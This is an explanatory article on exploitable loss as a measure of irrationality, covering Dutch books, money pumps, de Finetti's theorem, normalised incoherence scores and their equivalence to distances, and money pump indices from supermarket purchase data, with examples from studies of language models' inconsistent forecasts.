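# Exploitable loss as a measure of an agent's irrationality

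## How inconsistent beliefs and preferences can be made to lose money

Exploitable loss is a proposed measure of how irrational an agent is, where an agent is anything that acts on beliefs or preferences, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. If an agent's beliefs are inconsistent or its preferences are circular, an adversary can sometimes offer it bets or trades that it finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it worse off whatever happens. Exploitable loss is the largest loss the adversary can guarantee, divided by some measure of the size of the bets. The idea is that the more irrational the agent is, the more an adversary can extract from it.

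The English philosopher Frank Ramsey observed in 1926, almost in passing, that inconsistency can cost money. In *La prévision* (1937), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting prices, and called them incoherent when they exposed their holder to a sure loss. The attempt to measure incoherence came much later. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane objected that de Finetti had only divided prices into coherent and incoherent ones, though some incoherent prices are surely worse than others.

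### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. An agent with credence *x* in rain can calculate what the bet is worth by averaging the two payoffs, each weighted by its probability: *x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × 0 = *x*. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how to reverse this calculation to measure belief. If the agent is offered the bet at various prices, it will want to buy at low prices and sell at high ones, and the price at which it is indifferent is its credence in rain.

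Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. The adversary sells it a bet on each outcome at the price the agent considers fair.

| | Bet on rain | Bet on no rain | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Agent collects if it rains | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent collects if it stays dry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Net result if it rains | +0.40 | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Net result if it stays dry | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.20 |

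The agent pays 1.20 for the two bets and collects 1, so it loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. The adversary needs to know only the two prices, not the chance of rain. Each bet is fair by the agent's own credences, since it expects to win 0.40 with probability 0.6 and lose 0.60 with probability 0.4, which averages to zero. Together the bets lose money because paying 0.60 for the bet on no rain has the same effect on the agent's wealth as selling the bet on rain for 0.40. The agent is in effect buying the bet on rain at 0.60 and selling it at 0.40. If its two credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.4 each, the adversary would have bought both bets from it for 0.80 and collected 1.

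A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept even though together they guarantee a loss. The size of the loss can depend on the outcome. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He will pay £50 for a bet that pays £100 if she is both, and he will sell for £40 a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist. These two trades leave him £10 down. If Sarah is both, the payouts cancel, and if she is not an astrophysicist, neither bet pays, so in either case he loses £10. If she is an astrophysicist but not an activist, he must also pay out £100, and he loses £110. The adversary is therefore guaranteed only £10.

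Treating credences as prices relies on assumptions that can fail. One is that the agent values each unit of money equally and will therefore accept a bundle of bets if it accepts each bet in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the counterexample of a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 of them for the bus. He might take either of two bets costing 2 dollars but refuse to take both, since losing both would leave him without the fare. Another assumption is that placing a bet does not change the odds. Someone quite sure that he will buy no bets today should not pay 90p for a bet that pays £1 if he buys none, because buying it makes the proposition false.

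De Finetti tried to limit this problem by keeping the stakes small, though Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with small sums. Another remedy is to have the bets pay out in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, instead of money. But Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the usual way of defining utility starts from preferences that already obey strict axioms, and those axioms imply the laws of probability without any betting. Schervish and colleagues avoid the difficulty by imagining a bookmaker who posts prices and has to honour them. This is a reasonable starting point for the mathematics, but the loss then depends directly on the posted prices, and it reflects the agent's beliefs only so far as they would lead the agent to post those prices.

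### De Finetti's theorem

Which credences are safe? The answer needs a list of the propositions on which the agent must name a price, its event set. Suppose that whenever the list contains two propositions it also contains "one or the other", and that it contains the negation of everything on it. Suppose too that the adversary may make the agent buy or sell any finite number of bets on these propositions, in any finite quantity, at the agent's prices. *Coherence of countably many bets* (2013) gives de Finetti's result in this form. No Dutch book against the agent exists if, and only if, its credences meet three conditions:

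- Every credence lies between 0 and 1.
- A proposition that is bound to be true gets credence 1.
- When two propositions cannot both be true, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of the credences in each.

Credences that meet the conditions form a probability distribution and are called coherent. The agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is incoherent, because "rain or no rain" is certain to be true and the two credences should therefore sum to 1, not 1.2. An agent is also incoherent if it has credence 0.4 in one proposition, 0.2 in a second that excludes the first, and 0.5 in "one or the other". It will buy the two separate bets for a total of 0.60 and sell the combined bet for 0.50, so it loses 0.10 whether one of the propositions is true or neither is.

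The converse of the Dutch book theorem is that an agent whose credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, is not open to a Dutch book. Hájek thinks that writers on the subject often neglect this converse. If every agent were open to a Dutch book, being open to one would not count against incoherent agents. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955.

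The restriction to finitely many bets matters because, with infinitely many, even a perfectly rational agent can be led into a sure loss, so the loss is no longer good evidence of a fault. Hájek retells a story by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden. Each piece is worth taking whatever else she takes, yet taking them all is a disaster.

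The result is exact within its limits, but it only classifies agents as coherent or incoherent, without measuring how incoherent they are. An agent with credence 0.51 in rain and 0.50 in no rain is incoherent, and so is an agent with credence 0.9 in each. On a pair of unit bets, the first agent loses 0.01 and the second loses 0.80.

### The money pump

Preferences can also be inconsistent. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A university offers an academic a choice of three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank outweighs the slightly lower pay. But the academic prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between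 those two is large enough to outweigh the difference in rank.

The academic starts with contract A. The dean offers to exchange it for C in return for $20, and the academic accepts. The academic then pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The academic now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. Nothing in the academic's preferences stops the dean from repeating these trades, so "money pump" is a fair name for the scheme.

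For the pump to work, the agent must be willing to pay something, however little, to get what it prefers. Gustafsson defends this by arguing that anyone who really prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin. The agent must also consider each offer without looking ahead to later ones. An academic who saw the whole sequence in advance would stop at C, so Gustafsson finds the simple pump unconvincing and builds others that work against agents who look ahead. The Dutch book on rain works even if the agent looks ahead, because the adversary can place both bets at the same time.

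Circular preferences can arise in ordinary ways, and Gustafsson mentions majority voting as one source. Suppose a third of a firm's board ranks three plans in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds of the board then favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. If the firm decides by majority vote, its preferences are circular even though no member's are.

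The standard that such agents violate is expected utility theory. It concerns prospects, meaning outcomes or gambles over outcomes, and rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y when both gambles give the same thing otherwise.
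- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.

If an agent satisfies all four conditions, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. Such preferences are called coherent. The academic's preferences are not coherent because they violate transitivity.

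Gustafsson argues that there are good money pumps against violations of the first three axioms and something close to one against violations of continuity. His arguments need more assumptions than de Finetti's theorem does, chiefly that an agent partway through a series of choices considers only the options still open to it. Some of the axioms are also more disputed than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality constrains the judgements an agent has made but doesn't require the agent to make any.

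### Test, measure and reason to change

People put exploitability to three different uses, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Exploitable loss can serve as a test of whether an agent is incoherent. For credences, de Finetti's theorem makes this test exact, because it shows that, given the event set and the rules for betting, an agent's credences are incoherent if and only if some set of bets it would accept guarantees it a loss.

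An agent's exploitable loss can measure how incoherent the agent is. This is of practical interest to statisticians, many of whom test every hypothesis at the same significance level, however precise their data. That practice is incoherent by de Finetti's standard. *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed‐Level Testing* takes this incoherence as known and uses the rate of sure loss to separate slightly incoherent procedures from grossly incoherent ones.

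The loss can also give the agent a reason to change its credences. *'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* sets out the three premises of the argument for this: credences lead the agent to accept certain bets; incoherent credences lead it to accept bets that are certain to leave it worse off than it could have been; and credences that do this are irrational. Only the second premise is mathematical. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not determine which credences the agent should adopt. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 could avoid a Dutch book by moving to either 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.4.

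An agent can be exploitable without losing much or clearly having a reason to change her beliefs. Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, so it is bound to be true. Suppose someone who has not heard of the proof has a credence of 0.99 in the theorem. An adversary can pay her 0.99 for a bet that pays 1 if the theorem is true, making a certain profit of 0.01. She therefore fails the test, but her measured loss on that bet is small. It is much less clear whether she has a reason to change her credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Dutch books, it is doubtful that rationality requires people to hunt down such inconsistencies, and for most people the attempt would be hopeless and counterproductive.

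Hájek compares the bare possibility of a Dutch book to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. Never going to Venice would avoid that death, but nobody should cancel a trip for that reason alone. The decision depends on how likely the death is and what the trip is worth. Similarly, an agent deciding whether to repair its beliefs or preferences needs to know how likely it is to meet an adversary and how much that adversary could take. Exploitable loss is meant to measure only the second. The prediction that advanced AI agents will repair their preferences to avoid exploitation also depends on the losses being worth the trouble of preventing.

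Critics have disputed nearly every step of the argument. The raw loss doubles when the bets double, so it has to be divided by some measure of scale, and different choices give different scores. An agent's score also depends on which propositions it has to price. An adversary can exploit an inconsistency only if it can find it, which it may not be able to do when the logic is hard. Some agents avoid losing money while remaining incoherent, by looking ahead, sticking to a plan or declining to bet. Many philosophers hold that the loss is only a symptom of the real defect, which is inconsistency in how the agent values its options. A coherent agent can also still have false beliefs or make bad choices, and Hájek notes that a sure loss of a penny is far better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Removing an inconsistency also takes effort, which may outweigh the loss it would prevent.

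## From a guaranteed loss to a score

The raw loss does not measure how incoherent an agent is, because it grows with the stakes. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is certain to lose 0.20 if each bet pays 1, and 200 if each bet pays 1,000. When nothing limits the stakes, an adversary can take any sum from any incoherent agent, even one whose two credences add up to 1.0001.

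One response is to record only whether a Dutch book is possible, without measuring its size. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this for the probabilities that three language models gave to related events. They reasoned that multiplying all the stakes by the same number can make any non-zero payoff arbitrarily large. In two separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone who was not a Democrat would. In another two, it gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. Each pair counts as one violation, although the first adds up to 105% and the second to 123%.

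This was reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether a model's answers could count as a probability distribution at all before they tested how the model updates them. But the probabilities in the election pair add up to 105% and those in the Taiwan pair to 123%, and a yes-or-no test doesn't record that difference. A strict test also fails an agent for rounding. Someone who gives each of three equally likely outcomes a credence of 0.3333 has credences that sum to 0.9999, and an adversary can take a guaranteed 0.0001 from them.

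The scaling argument shows only that the raw loss is a bad measure. The interest on a loan also doubles when the loan doubles, so lenders divide the interest by the sum lent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) proposed doing the same for bets in *Two Measures of Incoherence*. They treated each bet as an investment by both parties and divided the sure loss by the amount invested. Doubling every bet then doubles both the loss and the investment, so their ratio stays the same. The difficulty is in defining the size of a bet.

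### Dividing by the size of the bets

In their 2002 paper Schervish and colleagues split the problem in two. They first measure the size of each single bet, and then combine those sizes into one number for the whole set of bets. They consider three sizes for a single bet:

- The neutral size is the stake, which for a bet on a proposition is the amount it pays if the proposition is true.
- The agent's largest possible loss is the price if the agent buys the bet, and the payout minus the price if the agent sells it.
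- The adversary's largest possible loss is the same quantity seen from the other side of the bet.

If the agent pays 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it wins, the three sizes are 1, 0.60 and 0.40. The agent could lose 0.60 and the other party could lose 0.40. Schervish and colleagues call these two possible losses escrows, the deposits that a cautious referee would demand from the parties before the bet. For a bet on a proposition, the two escrows add up to the stake, so the neutral size equals the stake, which is 1 here.

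Schervish and colleagues require the combined size of a set of bets to depend only on the sizes of the individual bets. If the set were measured as one big bet, gains and losses on different bets would cancel first. That cancelling is most of what detecting incoherence involves, and it hides the sizes of the individual bets. For example, the two bets on rain lose the agent 0.20 whatever happens, so its largest possible loss on the pair is also 0.20, and the ratio is 1. The ratio would also be 1 for an agent with credences of 0.51 and 0.50. Schervish and colleagues add some mild conditions, for example that the order of the bets makes no difference, that a bigger bet never reduces the total and that the total never exceeds the sum of the parts. The largest combined size that meets these conditions is the sum of the individual sizes, and the smallest is the size of the biggest bet, which they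 call the max.

There are three ways to measure the size of a single bet and two ways to combine the sizes of several bets, which gives six normalisations. Under each, the agent's score is the highest ratio of guaranteed loss to size that the adversary can achieve by choosing the bets. Against the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the adversary does best with equal stakes. If it staked 1 on rain and only 0.8 on no rain, the guaranteed loss would fall from 0.20 to 0.08. With equal stakes of 1, the scores are as follows.

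| How to measure a single bet | Size of each bet | Loss divided by the sum | Loss divided by the max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (the stake) | 1 | 0.20 / 2 = 0.10 | 0.20 / 1 = 0.20 |
| Agent's largest possible loss | 0.60 | 0.20 / 1.20 = 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 |
| Adversary's largest possible loss | 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 |

The adversary can sometimes raise the ratio of the agent's guaranteed loss to the sum the adversary puts at risk by leaving out a bet. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) gives an example that can be described as a race between three horses. Suppose the agent's credences that each horse will win are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. If the adversary sells it a bet on every horse, the agent pays 1.50 and collects 1, so it loses 0.50. The adversary puts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 at risk, a total of 1.50,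 so the ratio is one third. If the adversary sells only the first two bets, the guaranteed loss falls to 0.30 but the sum at risk falls to 0.70, and the ratio rises to three sevenths. The third bet would add 0.20 to the loss but 0.80 to the sum at risk.

The scores also apply to people who never quote odds, such as statisticians who use one significance level for every test. Suppose one of them has to decide from a single measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and always uses the best test with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting 0. This test is right for somebody whose credence in 0 is about 0.76 if the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.67 if the standard deviation is 2. The precision of the instrument doesn't affect how likely 0 was to begin with, so in effect the statistician buys a bet at 0.76 and sells the same bet at 0.67. Schervish and colleagues calculate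 that this habit scores 0.083 when they divide by the sum of the agent's possible losses, about half the score of the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6.

### The score as a distance

With two or three propositions, one can find the best bets by hand. For longer lists, the search is a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Computers solve such problems routinely. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use one in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to score language models' forecasts about share prices. They use the neutral/sum normalisation, so they look for the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake.

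Suppose the agent has credences *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ in *n* propositions. Let *v*ᵢ(*s*) be 1 if proposition *i* is true in outcome *s*, and 0 if it is false. Let *b*ᵢ be the amount the adversary stakes on proposition *i*, with a positive number for a bet it buys from the agent and a negative number for a bet it sells. The bet then earns the adversary *b*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ(*s*) − *c*ᵢ). The program is to choose *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ and a number *t* so as to

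maximise *t*

subject to Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ(*s*) − *c*ᵢ) ≥ *t* for every outcome *s*,

and Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The first constraint guarantees the adversary a profit of *t* whatever happens. The second limits the total stake to 1, because otherwise *t* could grow without limit. Replacing each *b*ᵢ with an amount bought minus an amount sold, both at least zero, keeps the program strictly linear. For the credences 0.6 and 0.6, the solution is for the adversary to sell half a unit of each bet, which gives *t* = 0.10.

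This number can also be described without reference to betting, as the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. The distance between two lists of credences is the largest gap between them on any single proposition. The proof uses the minimax theorem from game theory and has five steps.

1. Fix the adversary's bets. Its guaranteed profit is its profit in the worst outcome. That equals the lowest average profit it can have under any probability distribution over the outcomes, because an average is never below its smallest term, and a distribution that gives the worst outcome probability 1 makes the two equal. The score is therefore the maximum, over all bets, of the minimum, over all distributions, of the average profit.
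2. Let *π*ᵢ be the probability that a distribution gives to proposition *i*. The average profit under that distribution is Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*π*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ). The numbers *π*₁, …, *π*ₙ are coherent credences, and every coherent list of credences comes from some distribution.
3. The average profit is linear in the bets when the distribution is fixed, and linear in the distribution when the bets are fixed. Both range over closed, bounded sets that contain every mixture of their members. Under these conditions the minimax theorem says that the order of the two operations makes no difference. So the score is also the minimum, over all distributions, of the maximum, over all bets, of the average profit.
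4. In this order, the adversary chooses its bets with the distribution already fixed. A unit staked on proposition *i* earns on average at most the gap |*π*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|. With a total stake of 1, the adversary does best to put everything on the proposition with the largest gap, and its average profit is then the size of that gap.
5. It remains to choose the distribution. The minimum comes from the coherent credences whose largest gap from the agent's is as small as possible, and that smallest value is the score.

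The single bet in step 4 may well lose, so it doesn't guarantee a gain. The theorem is only that the two calculations give the same number. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, so both gaps are 0.1 and the score is 0.10, as before.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model put the probability that a standardised share return would fall between −1 and 0 at 0.4000, between 0 and 1 at 0.3833, and between −1 and 1 at 0.8167. The first two numbers should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. The adversary can buy a third of a unit of the bet on each narrow range, sell a third of a unit of the bet on the wide one, and keep about 0.011 whatever the return. Raising each narrow forecast by about 0.011 and lowering the wide one by the same amount would make the forecasts coherent.

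The distance also resolves the worry about rounding. Rounding to four decimal places moves a credence by at most 0.00005, so if the unrounded credences were coherent, the score cannot exceed 0.00005. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models for credences to four decimal places and found average scores from 0.002 to 0.199. The smallest is about 40 times the most that rounding could produce, and the largest is nearly 100 times the smallest. A test that only recorded whether each model was ever incoherent would not have shown these differences.

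The equivalence was known before it was applied to language models. De Bona and Finger (2014) proved it in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* and noted that Robert Nau had mentioned similar results in 1981. Their version also covers agents who state ranges of probability. Computer scientists had been measuring the inconsistency of databases by distance, while philosophers and statisticians measured the incoherence of people by their losses, and the two groups had taken little notice of each other. The equivalence gave De Bona and Finger a reply to critics who had dismissed some of the distances as mere geometry, since two of those distances equal the amount of money an adversary could collect.

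If the adversary may stake up to 1 on each proposition, instead of 1 in total, the score is the other distance, which is the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. The first three steps of the proof stay the same. In step 4 the adversary no longer has to choose between propositions, so it stakes a full unit on every one where there is a gap, and its average profit is the sum of the gaps. Capping each bet at 1 amounts to dividing by the biggest bet, so this is the neutral/max score. For the credences 0.6 and 0.6 it is 0.20.

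De Bona and Finger also found distances for the two escrows, again with the sum, and these measure proportional changes. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would have to cut both buying prices by a sixth to reach 0.5, and its score relative to its own possible losses is also one sixth, or 0.17. Buying both bets at 0.6 amounts to selling both at 0.4. Those selling prices would have to rise by a quarter to reach 0.5, and the score relative to the adversary's possible losses is also a quarter, or 0.25.

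The link between capped bets and distances is quite general. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (Nascimento, 2023) compares a planner's probabilities with those of the members of a group. It caps the whole bundle of bets, so that the bundle never pays or costs more than 1 in any outcome. The greatest amount by which the planner can then value a bundle above every member's valuation equals the total variation distance between the planner's probabilities and the nearest weighted average of the members'. For finitely many outcomes, this distance is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. In each of these results, the choice of cap determines which distance measures how far beliefs are from coherence.

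### How one fault can hide another

The philosopher Julia Staffel raised an objection to the neutral/sum score now known as the swamping problem. An agent with credence 0.6 in a proposition *p*, 0.5 in not-*p*, and 0.9 in a tautology (a proposition that is true by logic alone) has two separate faults. Its credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1.1, and it is less than certain of the tautology.

| Bets the adversary uses | Guaranteed loss | Neutral/sum | Neutral/max |
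|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and not-*p* | 0.10 | 0.10 / 2 = 0.05 | 0.10 / 1 = 0.10 |
| The tautology | 0.10 | 0.10 / 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 / 1 = 0.10 |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.20 / 3 = 0.07 | 0.20 / 1 = 0.20 |

Under neutral/sum, the adversary gets the highest ratio by betting on the tautology alone, and the agent scores 0.10. The score would still be 0.10 if the agent repaired the fault in *p* and not-*p* by lowering its credence in *p* to 0.5. Under neutral/max, the adversary gets the highest ratio by using all three bets, because a further bet no bigger than the biggest adds to the loss without adding to the size. The agent scores 0.20, and the same repair would lower this to 0.10.

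Combining two Dutch books under neutral/sum means adding their losses and adding their stakes, so the combined ratio always lies between the two original ratios. A second fault can therefore never push the score above that of the worse fault alone. If the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain made the same mistake about a hundred unrelated matters, it would still score 0.10 and count as less incoherent than an agent whose only fault was a credence of 0.89 in a single tautology. The distance ranks these two agents the same way, because it depends only on the largest gap, however many others there are.

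Staffel prefers neutral/max because she wants to measure how incoherent an agent is overall. She wants to explain how people, who will never be fully coherent, can come closer to the ideal and why this is worth doing. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek reports her argument that some way of nudging credences towards coherence always lowers the possible loss and improves accuracy. A score that counts only the worst fault is a poor guide to becoming more coherent, because most of the improvements a person could make would not change it.

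De Bona and Finger found and fixed a flaw in her first version of the measure, which allowed the adversary only one bet on each proposition, with a stake of either 0 or 1. Suppose an agent has credence 0.3 in *p*, 0.3 in *q*, 0.3 in "both" and 0.2 in "exactly one". The probabilities of *p* and *q* must add up to twice the probability of "both" plus the probability of "exactly one", but here the sums are 0.6 and 0.8. To exploit this, the adversary must stake twice as much on "both" as on each of the other three propositions, which it cannot do when every stake is 0 or 1, so the agent scores zero despite being incoherent. De Bona and Finger let the adversary stake any amount up to 1. It can then buy half a unit on *p* and half a unit on *q* for 0.30 in total, and sell one unit on "both" and half a unit on "exactly one" for 0.40. The payouts cancel in every outcome, so it keeps 0.10. With this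 change, the measure is neutral/max.

Adding up faults, however, can rank many small faults as worse than one large one. Imagine an agent with credences of 0.51 and 0.50 in each of a hundred unrelated pairs of opposites, and another with a single pair at 0.9 and 0.9. Under neutral/max the first scores 1.00 and the second 0.80, while under neutral/sum they score 0.005 and 0.40. It isn't obvious that neutral/max has the order right. The total also tends to grow with the number of propositions on which an agent has to name a price, so it is hard to compare agents who were asked about lists of different lengths. The largest gap always lies between 0 and 1, however long the list is. De Bona and Finger prove this bound, and also that the sum of the gaps is at least additive when one joins two separate sets of beliefs. None of the measures they study is guaranteed to have both properties, and they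 leave the choice to the user.

### Choosing a normalisation

The six scales do not all rank agents in the same order. Take an agent whose only fault is a credence of 0.01 in a contradiction, a proposition that cannot be true. The adversary sells it a bet on the contradiction for 0.01, and the agent is certain to lose everything it paid. Relative to the agent's own possible loss, the score is 1, the highest the scale allows, and it would also be 1 if the credence were 0.9. The neutral score is 0.01 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. So the neutral scores rank the agent with the 0.01 credence far below the one with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, while the scores based on the agent's own possible loss rank it far above.

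Schervish and colleagues give an example of this kind and count it in favour of the neutral size. The score based on the agent's possible loss also jumps from 1 at any positive credence in a contradiction to 0 at a credence of 0, whereas neutral scores change smoothly as long as the list of propositions is finite. The score based on the adversary's possible loss has a worse problem, because it can be infinite. An agent that is certain of rain and also certain of no rain will pay 1 for a bet that pays at most 1, so the adversary has nothing at risk and the agent's loss is divided by zero. These problems arise only when a price is at or beyond the limit of what the bet could be worth, but a measure of irrationality ought to handle such prices.

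The neutral size also has drawbacks. Schervish and colleagues could find no plain meaning for it in general, whereas the two escrows can be understood as deposits. It also depends on the units of the bet. If the agent quotes a price of 6 for a ticket paying 10, and the adversary buys a tenth of a ticket, the payoffs are those of an ordinary bet at 0.60, but the neutral size is a tenth as large. This does not worry Schervish and colleagues, since an incoherent agent need not price the two bets in proportion. For propositions, where every bet pays 1, the problem does not arise, and the neutral size has a plain meaning as the sum of the two deposits. They conclude that the neutral normalisations seem to have the better mathematical properties, but they continue to use all six.

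That attitude seems right, because the normalisations measure different things. Dividing by the agent's possible losses gives the share of its own capital it could be forced to give up. Dividing by the adversary's possible losses shows how tempting a target the agent is to an adversary with limited funds, and even the infinite score then makes sense, because the adversary needs no funds at all. Both scores describe markets as much as beliefs. The neutral size is best suited to measuring how far an agent's beliefs are from coherence, since the resulting score is a plain distance between credences and treats a gap of 0.1 the same wherever it occurs.

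Even then, one must choose between measuring the worst fault and measuring the total, and Schervish and colleagues' conditions allow a range of normalisations in between. De Bona and Finger also let each credence carry its own weight, so that changing a belief the agent is confident of counts for more than changing a guess. De Finetti's theorem does not settle these choices. A statement that one agent is twice as irrational as another is therefore incomplete without the normalisation and the propositions on which the agents had to bet. Scoring inconsistent choices among goods also requires choosing a divisor.

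## Scoring inconsistent choices by the money that can be extracted

Few people quote odds, but nearly everyone buys things, and purchases can be as inconsistent as betting prices. A shopper chooses quantities at given prices, whereas in betting the agent sets the prices and the adversary chooses the quantities. Since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, economists have tested whether people act on stable preferences by comparing what they bought with what else they could have afforded.

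*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) opens with a simple case, told here with apples and pears. A shopper visits a market two weeks in a row, and the prices of the two fruits swap between visits.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of 1 apple and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 1 pear | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 apple and 2 pears |
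| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 apples and 1 pear |

In week 1 she could have bought the other bundle and had 1 left over, so she seems to prefer 1 apple and 2 pears. In week 2 she seems to prefer the other bundle.

### The revealed preference axiom

A shopper reveals a preference for one bundle over another by buying the first when the second cost no more. The preference is strict if the second cost less, because she could then have bought it and had money left over. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out any chain of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The fruit shopper violates the axiom with a chain of two purchases.

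Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some utility function that increases with the amount of every good makes each purchase the best one the shopper could afford at the time. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) compares this theorem with de Finetti's. Both give an exact test of consistency that uses only the agent's own answers, so nobody has to know what the agent ought to believe or want.

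Like a yes-or-no test for Dutch books, the test doesn't measure how large a violation is. According to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), real purchase records very commonly violate the axiom, so economists want to know by how much.

### Afriat's index and the money pump index

In 1973 Afriat proposed a score based on a number *e* between 0 and 1. A purchase counts as evidence of preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than *e* times what the shopper spent. As *e* falls, fewer comparisons count and the violations disappear. Afriat's index is the highest *e* at which none remains (strictly, the upper limit of such values). The fruit shopper spent 5 each week, and the other bundle cost 4. At any *e* above 0.8 she still strictly prefers each bundle to the other, and at 0.8 neither preference is strict, so her index is 0.8. One can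 read this as saying that her choices make sense if she doesn't mind wasting up to a fifth of her budget.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed scoring inconsistent choices by the money an adversary could extract. The adversary starts with 1 apple and 2 pears. In week 1 it sells them to the shopper for 5 and buys 2 apples and 1 pear for 4. In week 2 it sells those to the shopper for 5 and buys 1 apple and 2 pears for 4. It ends with its original stock and a profit of 2. The money pump index is this profit divided by the shopper's total spending, or 2/10 = 0.2.

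For a cycle of *n* purchases, write *p*ₖ for the prices at purchase *k*, *x*ₖ for the bundle, and *p*ₖ·*x*ₖ for its cost. The index is

Σₖ *p*ₖ·(*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / Σₖ *p*ₖ·*x*ₖ,

where the bundle after the last is the first. The divisor is what the shopper spent on the purchases in the cycle. This corresponds to dividing a Dutch book by the sum of the agent's possible losses.

In the fruit example both indices show a fifth of the money at stake, but they can differ. Shrinking the budgets breaks a cycle at its weakest link, so Afriat's index depends only on that link, whereas the money pump index adds up the losses on all the links.

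A shopper with many purchases may have many cycles, and Echenique and colleagues take the mean or median over them. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three shopping trips, on which the shopper spends 11, 9 and 15. An adversary could extract 5 of the 20 spent on the first two trips (an index of 0.25), 3 of the 24 spent on the last two (0.125), or 7 of the 35 spent on all three (0.20). The mean index is 0.19. Without the third trip it would have been 0.25, so the extra inconsistency lowers the score, much as adding a mild fault to a worse one does when the loss from a Dutch book is divided by the sum of the stakes.

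### What the supermarket records show

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to checkout records of 494 households in a large city in the American Midwest, covering two years from June 1991. They grouped each household's food purchases into 26 four-week periods. The axiom was violated by 396 households (80%), and all but one of these did so within a single pair of periods. Most of the violations were small. The index was around 6%, or about $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213.

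They examined only cycles of up to four periods, because longer ones are too numerous to list. Kader estimated the mean over cycles of every length and got almost the same average across households, 6.07% compared with their 6.10%. Some households did much worse, and the highest index for any single cycle was 40%.

Even the 6% may overstate the inconsistency. The records give shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons and may have paid less. Echenique and colleagues tested whether pricing errors about as variable as the coupon discounts could explain the violations, and found that they could explain every one. The test is biased towards that result, but even so, they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of its size before the test rejected rationality for about 5% of the violations.

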